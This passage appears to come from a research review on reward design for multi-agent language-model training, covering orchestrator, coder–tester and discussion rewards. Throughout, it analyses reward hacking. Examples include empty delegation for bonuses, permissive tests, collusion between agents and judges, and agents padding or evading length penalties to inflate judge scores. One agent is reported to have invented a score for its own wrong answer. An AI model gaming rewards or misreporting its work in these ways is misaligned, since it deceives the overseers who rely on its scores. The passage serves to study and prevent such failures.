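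The reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for latency. To calculate latency, DeepSeek builds a graph of the agents' actions, showing which had to wait for others. It assigns each action a time, based on token counts at fixed speeds plus the measured running time of tools, and adds up the times along the longest path. With fixed speeds, a team isn't penalised when a busy server generates tokens slowly.

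This is close to Moonshot's count of critical steps, but DeepSeek subtracts latency from the reward, while Moonshot uses a limit. Moonshot rewards starting workers and finishing subtasks, while DeepSeek rewards delegation and messages. In its account of the reward, DeepSeek does not specify the weights, whether the bonus shrinks during training, or whether the teammates learn along with the lead.

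If the bonus stays in place, the latency penalty would not prevent all empty collaboration. Suppose the lead plans for 5 minutes, two teammates work in parallel for 20 and 30 minutes, and the lead needs another 5 minutes to combine their work. The longest path is 5 + 30 + 5 = 40 minutes. A third teammate could spend 25 minutes exchanging messages that nobody waits for, which might earn a bonus without lengthening the path. If the lead then spends 10 minutes testing the final program, the path grows to 50 minutes, so the penalty could discourage this check if it rarely finds anything. These are inferences from the form of the reward, and DeepSeek reports no evidence of either behaviour.

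*E³-Orch* (2026), another method that trains the orchestrator and freezes the workers, subtracts the cost of carrying out the plan from the reward. If that cost includes every worker's tokens, useless work lowers the reward even when it doesn't delay the result. *E³-Orch* also replaces the bonus for delegating with one for plans that are complete and executable.

DeepSeek tested its team on two software benchmarks, giving the team and a single agent the same time limits. Scores are in per cent.

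| Benchmark and time limit | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, 1 hour | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| ProgramBench, 8 hours | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| FrontierSWE v2, 1 hour | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2, 20 hours | 28.2 | 32.9 |

The team was ahead at every time limit. On ProgramBench, where a run counts only if it scores at least 0.95, the team led by about four runs out of 516 at one hour and about 50 at eight hours. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary and compares the best team set-up it observed with the best single-agent set-up available. Like Moonshot, it does not match total computation or test a team trained without the bonus.

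### Five ways to game a team's reward

Zhang's survey lists empty parallel work as one of five recurring failures in rewards for teams. According to Zhang, researchers have reported all five and directly measured at least two.

- **Empty parallel work:** the orchestrator starts useless workers to collect a bonus for parallelism.
- **Free-riding:** an agent idles but shares the credit.
- **Padded messages:** agents write longer messages because a judge scores each message.
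- **Needless tool calls:** agents make redundant calls because successful calls earn a reward.
- **Collusion with the judge:** the agents and a judge from the same model family drift together, until the judge's scores say little about quality.

Empty parallel work, padded messages and needless tool calls all arise from rewarding an activity that is easier to produce than its intended benefit. Testers with their own reward can exploit it in a similar way. Free-riding fits less well with these examples, because an idle agent such as ReMA's reasoner gains nothing by idling.

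Some methods in the survey discourage needless tool calls by making the reward for a call depend on the final outcome. Delegation bonuses could likewise be given only when the run succeeds. In the earlier example, using one useful worker would then earn 0.70 × 1.23 = 0.86 and using ten trivial ones 0.50 × 1.50 = 0.75, so the useful worker would earn more even at full weights. But the beginner's attempt would earn only 0.40 × 1.22 = 0.49, slightly less than working alone. The change would remove the incentive for empty work but would bring back serial collapse, at least until a step limit made working alone less attractive.

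### What frozen workers cannot learn

Freezing the workers rules out incentive conflicts between trained roles, because only the orchestrator is learning. This matters particularly for the finish bonus, since workers rewarded for finished subtasks could learn to report unfinished ones as done and mislead the orchestrator. Frozen workers may still make false reports, go idle or withhold information, but training does not make them more likely to.

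The orchestrator can still learn bad habits, such as empty delegation. The workers are also frozen only during training. Moonshot says the workers in its tests are based on K2.5, the same model as the orchestrator, so what the model learned as an orchestrator may affect how it behaves as a worker.

The main drawback of freezing the workers is that they get no practice in reporting. The orchestrator sees only what a worker sends back, so a good report must include the important facts, state what the worker could not find and warn if the subtask made no sense. An orchestrator can learn to ask for all this in the system prompt, but it can only use abilities the workers already have. In Avalon-M1, where every agent was learning, peer reviews and offers of help became more common over training. Frozen workers could have changed in this way only if their instructions had changed.

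Workers can learn to report without the whole team learning at once. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a method that trains a search agent and freezes the model that reads its findings. The search agent's reward is the reader's accuracy with those findings minus its accuracy with the results of a basic search. This form of difference reward gives the search agent credit only for documents that help the reader answer. A trainer could alternate between the two designs, training the orchestrator with frozen workers and then the workers with a frozen orchestrator. Each role would learn with a partner that stayed fixed, although the workers would again need a reward that separates one worker's contribution from another's. Zhang's survey also includes WideSeek-R1, which trains a lead agent and parallel workers together to search for information.

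## Separate rewards for coders and testers

When one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, a computer can measure how good the program is by running it on tests known to be correct. It can also check whether the new tests are correct by running them on a program known to be correct. These checks can give each role its own reward, and both agents can learn at the same time, whereas Kimi's workers are frozen.

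A test, which consists of an input and the output a correct program should return, can be correct but useless. If the task is to sort a list, a test with a list of one number is almost sure to be correct, but almost every wrong program passes it. Rewarding a tester only for correct tests encourages permissive tests, meaning ones that most wrong programs pass.

### A team reward plus a reward for each role

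Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained a coder and a tester with a method they call AT-GRPO. Both agents read the problem, then the coder writes a program and the tester writes one test. If the program returns the expected output, the run ends. Otherwise both agents see the mismatch and revise their work, for up to four turns. Agent i's reward is

rᵢ = α × r_team + r_roleᵢ

with α set to 1 without tuning. The team reward is the share of the dataset's own tests that the program passes. The coder's per-role reward is mostly the same number, with small additions for a program that compiles and runs. The tester's per-role reward is the share of its tests that a reference solution, a program known to be correct, passes.

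The one-number sorting test earns the tester its full per-role reward. The way AT-GRPO compares outputs seems to keep the team reward from correcting this, even though the team loses its chance to fix a wrong program when a permissive test lets it through. At each turn, the trainer samples four candidate outputs from an agent in the same situation, scores them at once, and continues the run with the best one. All four candidate tests are therefore run on the same program, and the team reward adds the same amount to each test's score.

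Suppose the program passes 40% of the dataset's tests. The tester writes two trivial tests, both correct, and two hard tests, one with a wrong expected output.

| Candidate | Team reward | Per-role reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, right | 0.4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Trivial, right | 0.4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Hard, right | 0.4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Hard, wrong | 0.4 | 0 | −1.73 |

The trivial tests get a total advantage of +1.15 and the hard ones −1.15. Removing the team reward or raising α would leave every advantage unchanged. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and Zhao and colleagues do not report it. Completing a separate run from each candidate test would make the team reward depend on the test, but would require many more runs.

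It is also unclear whether the tester's reward was this simple. An appendix adds a mutation score, which measures how many deliberately broken versions of a program the tests catch. Permissive tests would score badly on it. But the main text omits this term, the formula sets it to zero when no mutation analysis is available, and the weights are printed as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, although the appendix requires them to add up to one.

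The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks, in per cent, for Qwen3 models of two sizes.

| System | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 10.5 | 22.9 |
| Single agent, trained with GRPO | 12.9 | 24.9 |
| Coder and tester, untrained | 13.1 | 30.0 |
| Coder and tester, ordinary GRPO | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Coder and tester, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 14.4 | 31.4 |
| Coder and tester, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 16.8 | 32.6 |

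With 8B models, the best team leads the trained single agent by 7.6 points, but the untrained team already leads it by 5.1. Most of the advantage comes from the workflow, in which a coder can revise its program after a failed test. Zhao and colleagues did not put the trained single agent into both programming roles, the control that Zeng and colleagues' teams mostly failed to beat. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar control only in a path-planning game, where agents trained alone and then combined solved 16% of the tasks, compared with 96% for agents trained together.

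The only ablation of the rewards also leaves out programming. In three puzzles, Zhao and colleagues replaced the detailed rewards with simpler ones that rewarded the team only for success and each role only for correct format. Success fell by 3 points in Sokoban and 4 in path planning, and stayed the same in Sudoku. Because the team and role rewards changed together and none of the puzzles has a tester, the results don't show the effect of the tester's own reward.

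Two other pieces of evidence about the tester are ambiguous. The first is that runs took fewer turns as training went on, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as closer collaboration. A run ends once the program passes, so either better programs or easier tests would shorten it. The share of wrong programs that pass would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report it. The second is an example of the tester's progress on a problem about sums of common divisors. The failed attempts leave out the expected output or put it in the wrong format, while the successful one gives the correct answer, 77, in the right format. One of the failed attempts had also given 77, so the example shows that the tester learned to follow the format, but not that it learned to find bugs.

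### A reward for telling right programs from wrong ones

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding a test whenever all the correct programs pass it encourages trivial and permissive tests. Their method, CURE, instead bases the reward on a common use of generated tests. A model writes several programs and several tests for a problem, and its answer is the program that passes the most tests. For this purpose, a set of tests is good if a correct program usually passes more of them than an incorrect one.

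Three probabilities determine how often that happens:

- **p_u** is the probability that a generated test is right.
- **p₀₁** is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test.
- **p₀₀** is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test, which requires the program's mistake to match the test's.

The first digit of each subscript shows whether the program is correct (1) or wrong (0), and the second shows the same for the test. Under the model's assumptions, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

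Now compare a right program with a wrong one on a single test. The right program gains a point on the wrong one with probability p_u(1 − p₀₁), when the test is right and catches the wrong program. It loses a point with probability (1 − p_u)p₀₀, when the test is wrong and the wrong program happens to agree with it. In all other cases they tie. The right program's average lead per test is therefore

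μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the right program wins with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

Take two testers with made-up probabilities. The last column assumes 16 independent tests.

| Tester | p_u | p₀₁ | p₀₀ | μ | Right program wins |
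|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 | 38% |
| Discriminating | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 99% |

With the permissive tester, the right and wrong programs each win 38% of the time and the rest are ties, so the tests are no better than chance at picking the right program. Yet a reward based only on whether tests are correct would be higher for this tester, because 90% of its tests are correct, compared with 80% for the other tester.

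To turn μ into a reward for a single test, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and the trainer runs every program on every test. A program counts as right if it passes all the dataset's own tests, so CURE needs no reference solution. Let W be the number of wrong programs and w the number of wrong programs that pass a given test. The test earns W − w if every right program passes it, and −w otherwise.

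Suppose ten of the 16 programs are wrong. A correct test that nine of the wrong programs pass earns a reward of 1, and a correct test that only three of them pass earns 7. An incorrect test that five of them pass earns −5. All the tests for a problem are run on the same 16 programs, and training compares those tests only with each other. The tester therefore gains nothing from a weaker coder, unlike the checker that was rewarded for each error it caught.

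The rule works poorly when none of the programs is right. Every test then meets the condition that all right programs pass it, so a nonsense test that every program fails would earn the maximum reward unless the trainer treats such problems separately. When all the programs are right, every test earns 0. *ZeroCoder* (2026), which trains a coder and a tester without any known tests or solutions, filters out problems that are too easy or too hard because their rewards carry little information.

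In CURE, one model writes both the programs and the tests. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, training raised the share of correct tests from a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.8% to 86.0%. The model's first program was correct 32.1% of the time, up from 25.6%, and the program selected using its tests was correct 44.4% of the time, up from 33.4%. So the programs improved, and the tests also became more useful for choosing among them. Format errors explain little of the improvement, since only 1% of this model's tests had them before training.

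Wang and colleagues also trained the 14B model for 100 steps with the simple reward they warn against. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the derived reward. If 80% of the tests were right in both cases, μ would be 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with the derived one. So the simple reward produced more permissive tests, but nothing close to the collapse in the made-up example within 100 steps.

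Using a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues report scores of 34.2% for AT-GRPO and 25.9% for CURE on CodeContests, and 35.3% and 31.2% on LiveCodeBench. CURE's scores here are for its first program, before it uses any tests. When CURE uses its tests to choose among 16 programs, it scores 34.1% on CodeContests and 42.7% on LiveCodeBench. It writes many more programs that way, so neither comparison shows which reward trains a better tester.

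### Opposed rewards

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues at Zhejiang University (2026) trained a coder and a tester against each other, with separate weights for each. The coder's reward rises when its program passes the tester's tests, and the tester's reward rises when the program fails them. In AT-GRPO and CURE, by contrast, the coder's reward comes from the dataset's tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues consider those tests inadequate because even carefully made benchmarks typically have only three to five per problem. *ATGen* (2025) also rewards a tester both for correct expected outputs and for making a buggy program fail.

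For each problem, Code-A1's coder writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests aimed at it. The trainer runs every test on a reference solution and discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier one. If a test's expected output is wrong, the trainer corrects it. A correct program therefore never fails because of a tester's mistake, and the tester cannot gain reward by wrongly failing one.

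The tester's reward balances valid tests against hard ones. On a problem with no stored tests from earlier attempts, it is

R = α × V + (1 − α) × (1 − P)

where V is the share of tests that were valid as written, with the right expected output, and P is the share of the checked tests that the program passes. This α is unrelated to the one in AT-GRPO. The table applies the formula to three invented sets of tests.

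| Set of tests | V | P | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hard, mostly right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Hard, outputs mostly guessed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Only the middle setting favours tests that are both hard and mostly right. The ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model supports this. The Zhejiang group scored testers by the share of tests that are right multiplied by the share of planted bugs they catch. This score was 7.14 with α at 0.5 and 3.94 with α at 0, where training became unstable. With α at 1, the tester settled on trivial tests, and the coder's reward was inflated. That setting is close to the per-role reward in the main text of *Stronger-MAS*, so this result is the best available evidence that such a reward, used alone, leads to permissive tests.

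When a problem has been tried before, the trainer adds tests from the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs failed. The coder's reward is then the average of its pass rates on old and new tests, and the tester's reward depends on whether its new tests are harder than the old ones. A test leaves the store once programs have passed it often enough. Reusing old tests keeps the coder from reintroducing a bug after the tester has moved on to another.

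The next table shows each coder's average accuracy on three benchmarks, in per cent. The "One model in both roles" setup used the same weight of 0.5 between validity and difficulty, but its tester could not see the programs.

| Coder's training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
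| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 is ahead at every size, but its lead over training with the dataset's own tests is one point or less, and only about a third of a point at 7B. Its coders do learn from tests missing from the datasets. One problem asks for all distinct triples in a list that add up to a target. A program that did not skip repeated triples passed all of the dataset's tests. After training, the tester tried lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, for which the program returns the same triple twice.

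The ablations suggest that Code-A1's advantage comes from letting the tester see the program. Hiding the program from the 1.5B tester lowered the coder's average from 56.95 to 55.00, below the 55.88 of a single model in both roles, which also could not see the programs. Separate weights alone therefore seem to bring no benefit, though these are single results with small gaps. Removing the Mistake Book instead lowered the average to 55.78.

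Training the coder and tester against each other may matter less than the tests it produces. The Zhejiang group also trained a new coder in the ordinary way, using the trained tester's tests as a fixed set. That coder reached 56.75, almost the same as the coder trained against the tester.

Opposing rewards also did not produce a tester that catches more bugs in general. With five tests per problem, the tester from the one-model baseline caught more planted bugs than Code-A1's tester at every model size, for example 55.6% compared with 53.1% at 7B. Code-A1's tests were correct more often, so its combined score was slightly higher.

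### Collusion and shared mistakes

The Zhejiang group chose separate weights because it expected one model in both roles to collude with itself if it could see the code. The model could write trivial tests as the tester and pass them as the coder, and its gain as the coder would make up for its loss as the tester. The formula bears this out. With no stored tests and α at 0.5, the coder earns P and the tester earns 0.5V + 0.5(1 − P). Together they earn

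0.5 + 0.5V + 0.5P

which is highest when every test is valid and the program passes all of them. Seeing the program makes this easier, because the tester can pick inputs that the program handles correctly.

However, this sum affects training only if the trainer adds the two rewards. GRPO computes each output's advantage from that output's own reward, so a trivial test gets no credit for the coder's gain, and it scores worse than a harder valid test of the same program. With shared weights, updates to one role also change the other, but the formula does not push these changes towards collusion. Training would favour collusion between two separate models if both were rewarded with the sum. On this reading, separate rewards do more to prevent collusion than separate weights do. The Zhejiang group did not test its concern, since its one-model baseline was never given the programs.

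A coder and a tester can also agree on something false even when neither gains by being lenient with the other. If both misread the problem in the same way, a wrong program can pass a wrong test, which is the event that p₀₀ measures. *CoSPlay* (2026), which improves programs with self-generated tests and no further training, gives an example in which a generated test has a valid input but a wrong expected output, so a wrong program passes and a correct reference solution fails. Such mistakes also weaken CURE's guarantee, which assumes independent tests, because 16 tests based on the same misreading provide little more evidence than one.

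Training can reinforce such agreement when nothing outside the two roles corrects it. *False Frontiers* (2026) measures this in a different pair of agents, one that writes search questions and one that answers them, which learn from each other's feedback. An audit compared their answers with the sources at each of 129 training steps. From the second round of training onwards, the two agents agreed more and more often on wrong answers, without a matching rise in the share of true answers. The paper calls this "co-cheating", without implying that the agents intend to coordinate. Harder questions could explain an increase in wrong answers, but not in agreement on them. As a remedy, the paper proposes training additional solvers on one part of the sources and having them score questions from the other part.

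AT-GRPO, CURE and Code-A1 guard against mistakes shared by the coder and tester by checking their work against tests or solutions that neither agent wrote. AT-GRPO uses both the dataset's tests and a reference solution, CURE uses only the tests, and Code-A1 uses only the reference solution. Flaws in these tests or solutions can lead to wrong rewards. In CURE, if a wrong program passes the dataset's tests, it counts as correct, and a good test that catches the error loses reward.

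### Conflicts from the rule and from the roles

The reward rule, rather than the tester's role, causes permissive tests. A reward for validity alone makes the tester prefer easy inputs, because it can predict their outputs. CURE's reward and Code-A1's middle setting keep the same roles but remove most of this incentive. Collusion also depends on the reward rule, because it requires one role to earn reward when the other succeeds on easy tests.

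The roles also create a conflict that is harder to remove, because any reward for finding errors is highest when the coder does badly. Code-A1's tester gets its highest reward for tests that every program fails, but if all the programs score zero, they have the same advantage and the coder learns nothing. Code-A1 limits this problem by making the tester predict each output, which is difficult for extreme inputs. When the Zhejiang group dropped that requirement, the tester's combined score fell from 7.14 to 2.43, while the coder's average fell only from 56.95 to 56.59.

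Whether this conflict does harm depends on how much the tester can influence the coder. In CURE and Code-A1, the coder finishes its programs before seeing any tests, so the tester cannot leave bugs unexposed so that it can catch them later. In AT-GRPO's workflow, the coder reads the failed test and revises. If a tester in that loop were rewarded for every failure over the whole run, it could earn more by revealing one bug per turn than by writing a single test that exposes them all. AT-GRPO avoids this because it scores each test immediately and does not reward failures. A trainer who replaced its tester reward with one for catching bugs would also have to decide whether to count failures in later turns. Where good tests already exist, a trained tester may not be needed. In the coding workflow of *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a tool runs the tests, and training updates only the planner, the coder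 and an agent that reviews failed attempts.

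## Scoring each contribution to a team discussion

Unlike a program or a test, most of what agents say in a discussion cannot be run on a computer. Whether a message helped depends on what its readers already knew. This matters most in a hidden-profile task, where every agent sees some shared facts and some private ones. *Consilience* (2026) defines such tasks as ones where private evidence reaches the group only when an agent states it. If the shared facts favour a wrong answer, a team fails when its agents withhold what only they know, repeat what everybody knows, or agree too soon.

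A team reward gives agents a reason to speak up, as it did in the sorting task of Jha and colleagues, but it credits a decisive fact no more than the chatter around it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, instead calculate the value of each stated fact, using a method they call CoSIR.

### What a fact is worth

In CoSIR's training task, two to four agents choose the best of four options. A table gives each option a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the option with the highest total is best. Each agent sees only part of the table. In 45% of the tasks, the ratings that everyone sees favour a wrong option.

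The table is small enough for a program to calculate how likely each option is to be best, given the ratings an agent has seen or heard. It counts every table that fits those ratings and has a single best option as equally likely. Chen and colleagues then define the team's surprisal as

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ(right option)

where Pᵢ is the probability based on agent i's information. If every agent has enough information to be sure of the right option, Φ is zero. The value of a message is the amount by which Φ falls when the other agents receive it.

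In the paper's example, only one of three agents knows that option A rates +1 for safety. When the other two hear this, the probability each assigns to the right option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the fact is worth two bits in total. Messages in training fail to reach a listener 30% of the time, so the trainer multiplies this value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 for every rating stated. The table applies the published rules to this example.

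| What an agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| States the rating for the first time | 2 × 0.7 − 0.01 = 1.39 |
| Repeats it after everyone has heard it | −0.01 |
| States a true rating that makes the right option look worse for now | −0.01 |
| Invents a false rating | −0.05 or less |
| Asks for the rating while its holder has yet to speak in the round | 2 |
| Asks for a rating it already has | −0.10 |

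If either of two facts in a message would settle the question alone, removing just one changes nothing, so a simple removal test would give both a value of zero. In such cases the trainer averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders of stating them, which gives each fact half the value.

An agent's credit for a request is the drop in surprisal that a truthful answer would bring, capped at two bits, multiplied by the chance that the agent holding the answer gets another turn. The trainer sets this credit when the request is made, so the reply doesn't affect it. An agent that leaves an answerable request unanswered loses 0.10.

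The trainer also collects private answers, which teammates never see. In each one, an agent chooses an option and writes down every option's total. Its score is the probability that its choice is best given its own information, plus the share of totals that match the ratings it has. The trainer does not check the choice against the right answer, so an agent can score highly for a wrong choice that its evidence supports. An agent gets no reward for copying the majority's choice unless the ratings support that choice, which should discourage early agreement.

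Dr. MAMR's influence reward favors steps that other agents follow, even if those steps are wrong. CoSIR instead rewards an agent for contributing facts that would help an ideal reader, whether or not its actual teammates use them.

### Credit for parts of a message

A single message can contain a useful fact, a stale one and a question, so each part receives separate credit. At every turn, the trainer samples 16 messages from the same point in the discussion, scores them all, and picks one at random to continue. A parser locates the parts of each message, and the tokens of each stated fact receive that fact's score. The tokens of a question receive the question's score minus the average for the 16 messages. If a message contains no question, its last sentence and end marker receive that credit instead, so the model can learn that it should have asked one before stopping. In private answers,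 the choice and each total also receive separate credit.

An agent can learn to ask questions from this comparison only if some of the samples contain one. Suppose the model asks a useful question in 1% of its messages. Then 85% of the groups contain no useful question for training to reinforce. Because the model may rarely ask useful questions early in training, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations. When the program ranks a request as the best available action, a frozen model rewrites one of the sampled messages to include it, or a template supplies the wording. The trainer scores up to two such examples and includes them in training with limited weight, but never uses them to continue the discussion.

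### Information rewards against a team reward

Chen and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on seven tasks not used in training. These include HiddenBench, where agents choose an option using private facts, and BenchForm, where an agent answers under pressure from its peers. Their main control, Outcome-RL, used the same starting models, rating task and demonstrations of asking, but rewarded only the team's final outcome. The table gives the average percentage score across the seven tasks.

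| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 |
| Team reward | 52.0 | 47.8 | 30.2 |
| Information rewards | 54.9 | 51.1 | 33.7 |

The paper adds up the seven scores, so an average lead of 3.0 to 3.6 points per task becomes a total lead of 21 to 25. On HiddenBench, the closest match to the training task, information rewards led to scores 7.7 points higher than the team reward did with Qwen3-8B and 5.4 points higher with Qwen3-4B, but about one point lower with Gemma.

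CoSIR also gives more feedback than Outcome-RL. It scores all 16 messages at every turn, whereas Outcome-RL scores only the discussion that took place. Some of CoSIR's lead may therefore come from having more scored examples rather than from measuring information.

Scores on BenchForm offer some evidence on agreeing too soon. Information rewards raised them by 0.6 to 3.3 points. The team reward raised them by 2.0 points with Qwen3-8B but lowered them by 4.4 points with Qwen3-4B. TalkHier, which adds a review and revision step without training, scored highest with all three models.

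Agents trained with information rewards also disclosed more of their private facts. On HiddenBench, the share they disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% with Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% with Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% with Gemma. In one case, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents left out the facts that one site's generator was destroyed and that another site was the only one with a full staff, and the team chose wrongly. After training, the agents stated both facts in the first round, and all four chose correctly.

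A language-model judge, using the failure categories of Cemri and colleagues, still found information withholding in 18.7% of conversations after training, compared with 18.5% before. It found fewer conversations in which agents ignored teammates' input (26.3% before, 22.8% after) or proceeded without a needed clarification (36.4% before, 32.0% after). The judge labels whole conversations, so it can miss a rise in the number of facts disclosed. Neither analysis includes Outcome-RL, so we can't tell whether a team reward would have changed these behaviors as much.

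Repetition did not fall either: the judge found repeated steps in about 85% of conversations both before and after training. One reason may be that messages were delivered unreliably in training. In the three-agent example, a speaker doesn't know who missed its message, and repeating it is worth 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 bits on average, far more than the penalty of 0.01. Repeating an important fact therefore made sense in training, though it may waste time where every message arrives.

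### A bonus for persuasion

Agents in a debate usually have the same information, so the greater danger is that a confident mistake wins. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that first answer a question separately and then revise their answers after reading each other's. A trained language model, which the paper calls a verifier, scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. In tests, the verifier was 91% to 92% accurate. An agent's reward for a turn combines the score for its own answer with the average score of all agents' later answers.

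Park and colleagues add bonuses for changing an answer for the better and for influencing others. The influence bonus depends on the agent's answer and on what the majority does next.

| Agent's answer | Majority goes from wrong to right | Majority goes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +β₁ | −β₁ |
| Wrong | +β₀ | −β₀ |

Under these rules, an agent is not rewarded simply for winning an argument, because it loses reward if it talks the majority out of a right answer. But the reward does not depend on who caused the change, so an agent can receive β₁ for a change of answer that another agent caused. If the trainer used the judge's verdicts to decide which answers are right, an agent could also gain reward by spreading a mistake that the judge accepts.

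The β₀ bonus, which is meant to reward wrong answers that contain a useful idea, can make a wrong first answer worth more than a right one. Suppose the judge is perfect, β₀ is 2, β₁ is 0, and every agent will be right by the end of a two-turn debate, whatever it answers first. An agent that starts with the right answer earns (1 + 1)/2 = 1, while one that starts with a wrong answer earns (0 + 1)/2 + 2 = 2.5. This follows from the published rules, but Park and colleagues do not report that agents learned to exploit this.

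In their experiment, the bonuses for influence had little effect. One measure counts the cases in which an agent is right and the majority switches to the right answer, minus those in which the agent is right and the majority abandons that answer. Raising β₁ from 0 to 2 increased this measure from 1.5% to 1.6%. The paper's text reports a slight decline for β₁ and a 17.2% improvement for β₀, but its table has the two result columns swapped. By the paper's own definitions, the measure for β₀ improved only from −2.3% to −2.0%.

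A bonus for following a correct majority had a larger effect. The share of cases in which an agent dropped a right answer when the majority was also right fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. Agents did not become more likely to give up a right answer to join a wrong majority, with that share going from 5.6% to 5.2%.

Training improved the debates as a whole. Agents trained on questions about whether one sentence follows from another improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns of debate on mathematics problems, while untrained agents fell to 64.0%. In a separate check without discussion, trained models did no better than untrained ones, so they had not simply learned the subject. But the prompt shows every agent the judge's score for each answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning to follow the highest score, which takes no persuasion. One untrained agent made up a score of 0.932 for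 its own wrong answer, which the judge had rated at 0.13.

The agents also learned tricks to get higher scores from the judge. They wrote very short answers until Park and colleagues penalised anything under 50 tokens, and then sometimes evaded the penalty by using other end markers. In the sentence task, they filled the required length with meaningless text. They also repeated tokens and added stray text after the final answer. Park and colleagues added a penalty or check for each trick, which greatly reduced the problem.

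### A judge for every action

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) replace fixed bonuses with a general-purpose judge. Their method, MAPPA, uses a Gemini model to score every action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, input, output and any error messages. In one team, a data engineer prepares files, a modeller trains a predictor on them, and an analyst makes the predictions. If the analyst fails because the data engineer never saved a file, the judge is instructed to assign the fault to the data engineer, a distinction that a plain team reward can't make.

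On 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a team of 4-billion-parameter models improved from 49.2% to 66.7%, and a team of 1.5-billion-parameter models from 24.2% to 29.2%. On 32 easier problems, the gains were 7.8 and 17.2 points, respectively. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, selected on the same problems. Li and colleagues did not train a team with a team reward for comparison, so the gains do not show that judging every action works better than a team reward.

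The data-science results include a possible sign of agents learning to do what the judge scores highly. Some tasks require predicting a category (classification) and others a number (regression).

| Measure | Start | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification runs, out of 16 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Successful regression runs, out of 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Data engineer's average score from the judge | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |

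The judge gave all three agents higher scores on regression tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to exploit this preference and so became specialists in regression. The evidence for this is weak. The later decline in classification was only two runs out of 16, and the judge may have scored regression higher because the agents did it better. The agents also can't choose their tasks, and a bonus that depends only on the task adds noise to training but on average doesn't favour any action over another. A better warning sign is that the data engineer's score rose between epochs 11 and 21 while the team's total successes fell from 16 to 14, though this change is also small.

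The scoring rule could reward unnecessary steps. MAPPA credits an action with the sum of its own score and the agent's later ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first of three mediocre actions scored at 0.6 each gets a credit of 1.8, while a single good action scored at 0.9 gets only 0.9. Li and colleagues report that the larger model's responses became shorter, so padding within responses does not seem to have been a problem, but this does not rule out extra actions.

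Their examples also show how a judge can reward the appearance of good reasoning. An agent working on a geometry problem had the right idea, noticed an error in one detail, dropped the whole idea and got stuck. The judge gave the agent 0.8 and praised its "excellent self-correction". If such scores are common, an agent could learn to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them. Li and colleagues warn about reward hacking in general and recommend tracking response lengths and tool use during training.

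### Twelve terms for one turn

A designer can score turns without a judge by writing out what makes a good turn, but the list soon gets long. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of three to answer questions with a search tool, using roles derived from earlier runs. Its reward for a turn has a base term, four bonuses and seven penalties, all with weights set by hand. The bonuses are for correct answers, supporting evidence, new evidence and well-grounded checking. Some of the penalties are for repeating evidence, answering too early, answering without support and never answering.

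They also tested whether giving each turn its own reward, in addition to the total for the run, helps. With the derived roles, the per-turn rewards raised exact-match accuracy from 29.5% to 30.0%, or one question in 200. Without the roles, they lowered it from 29.0% to 26.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so neither difference is strong evidence. All four versions kept the twelve terms in the total reward, so the test doesn't show whether the terms were useful.

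### When scored messages help

Scoring messages is most likely to reduce withholding when the trainer knows the right answer and what each listener has already heard. CoSIR has both because Chen and colleagues designed the task to provide them, and they note that open-ended work would need another way to value information. Even with both, disclosure on HiddenBench rose by only 5 to 9 points. When agents withhold information because each is rewarded for its own result, switching to a team reward is simpler, and it was enough in the sorting task.

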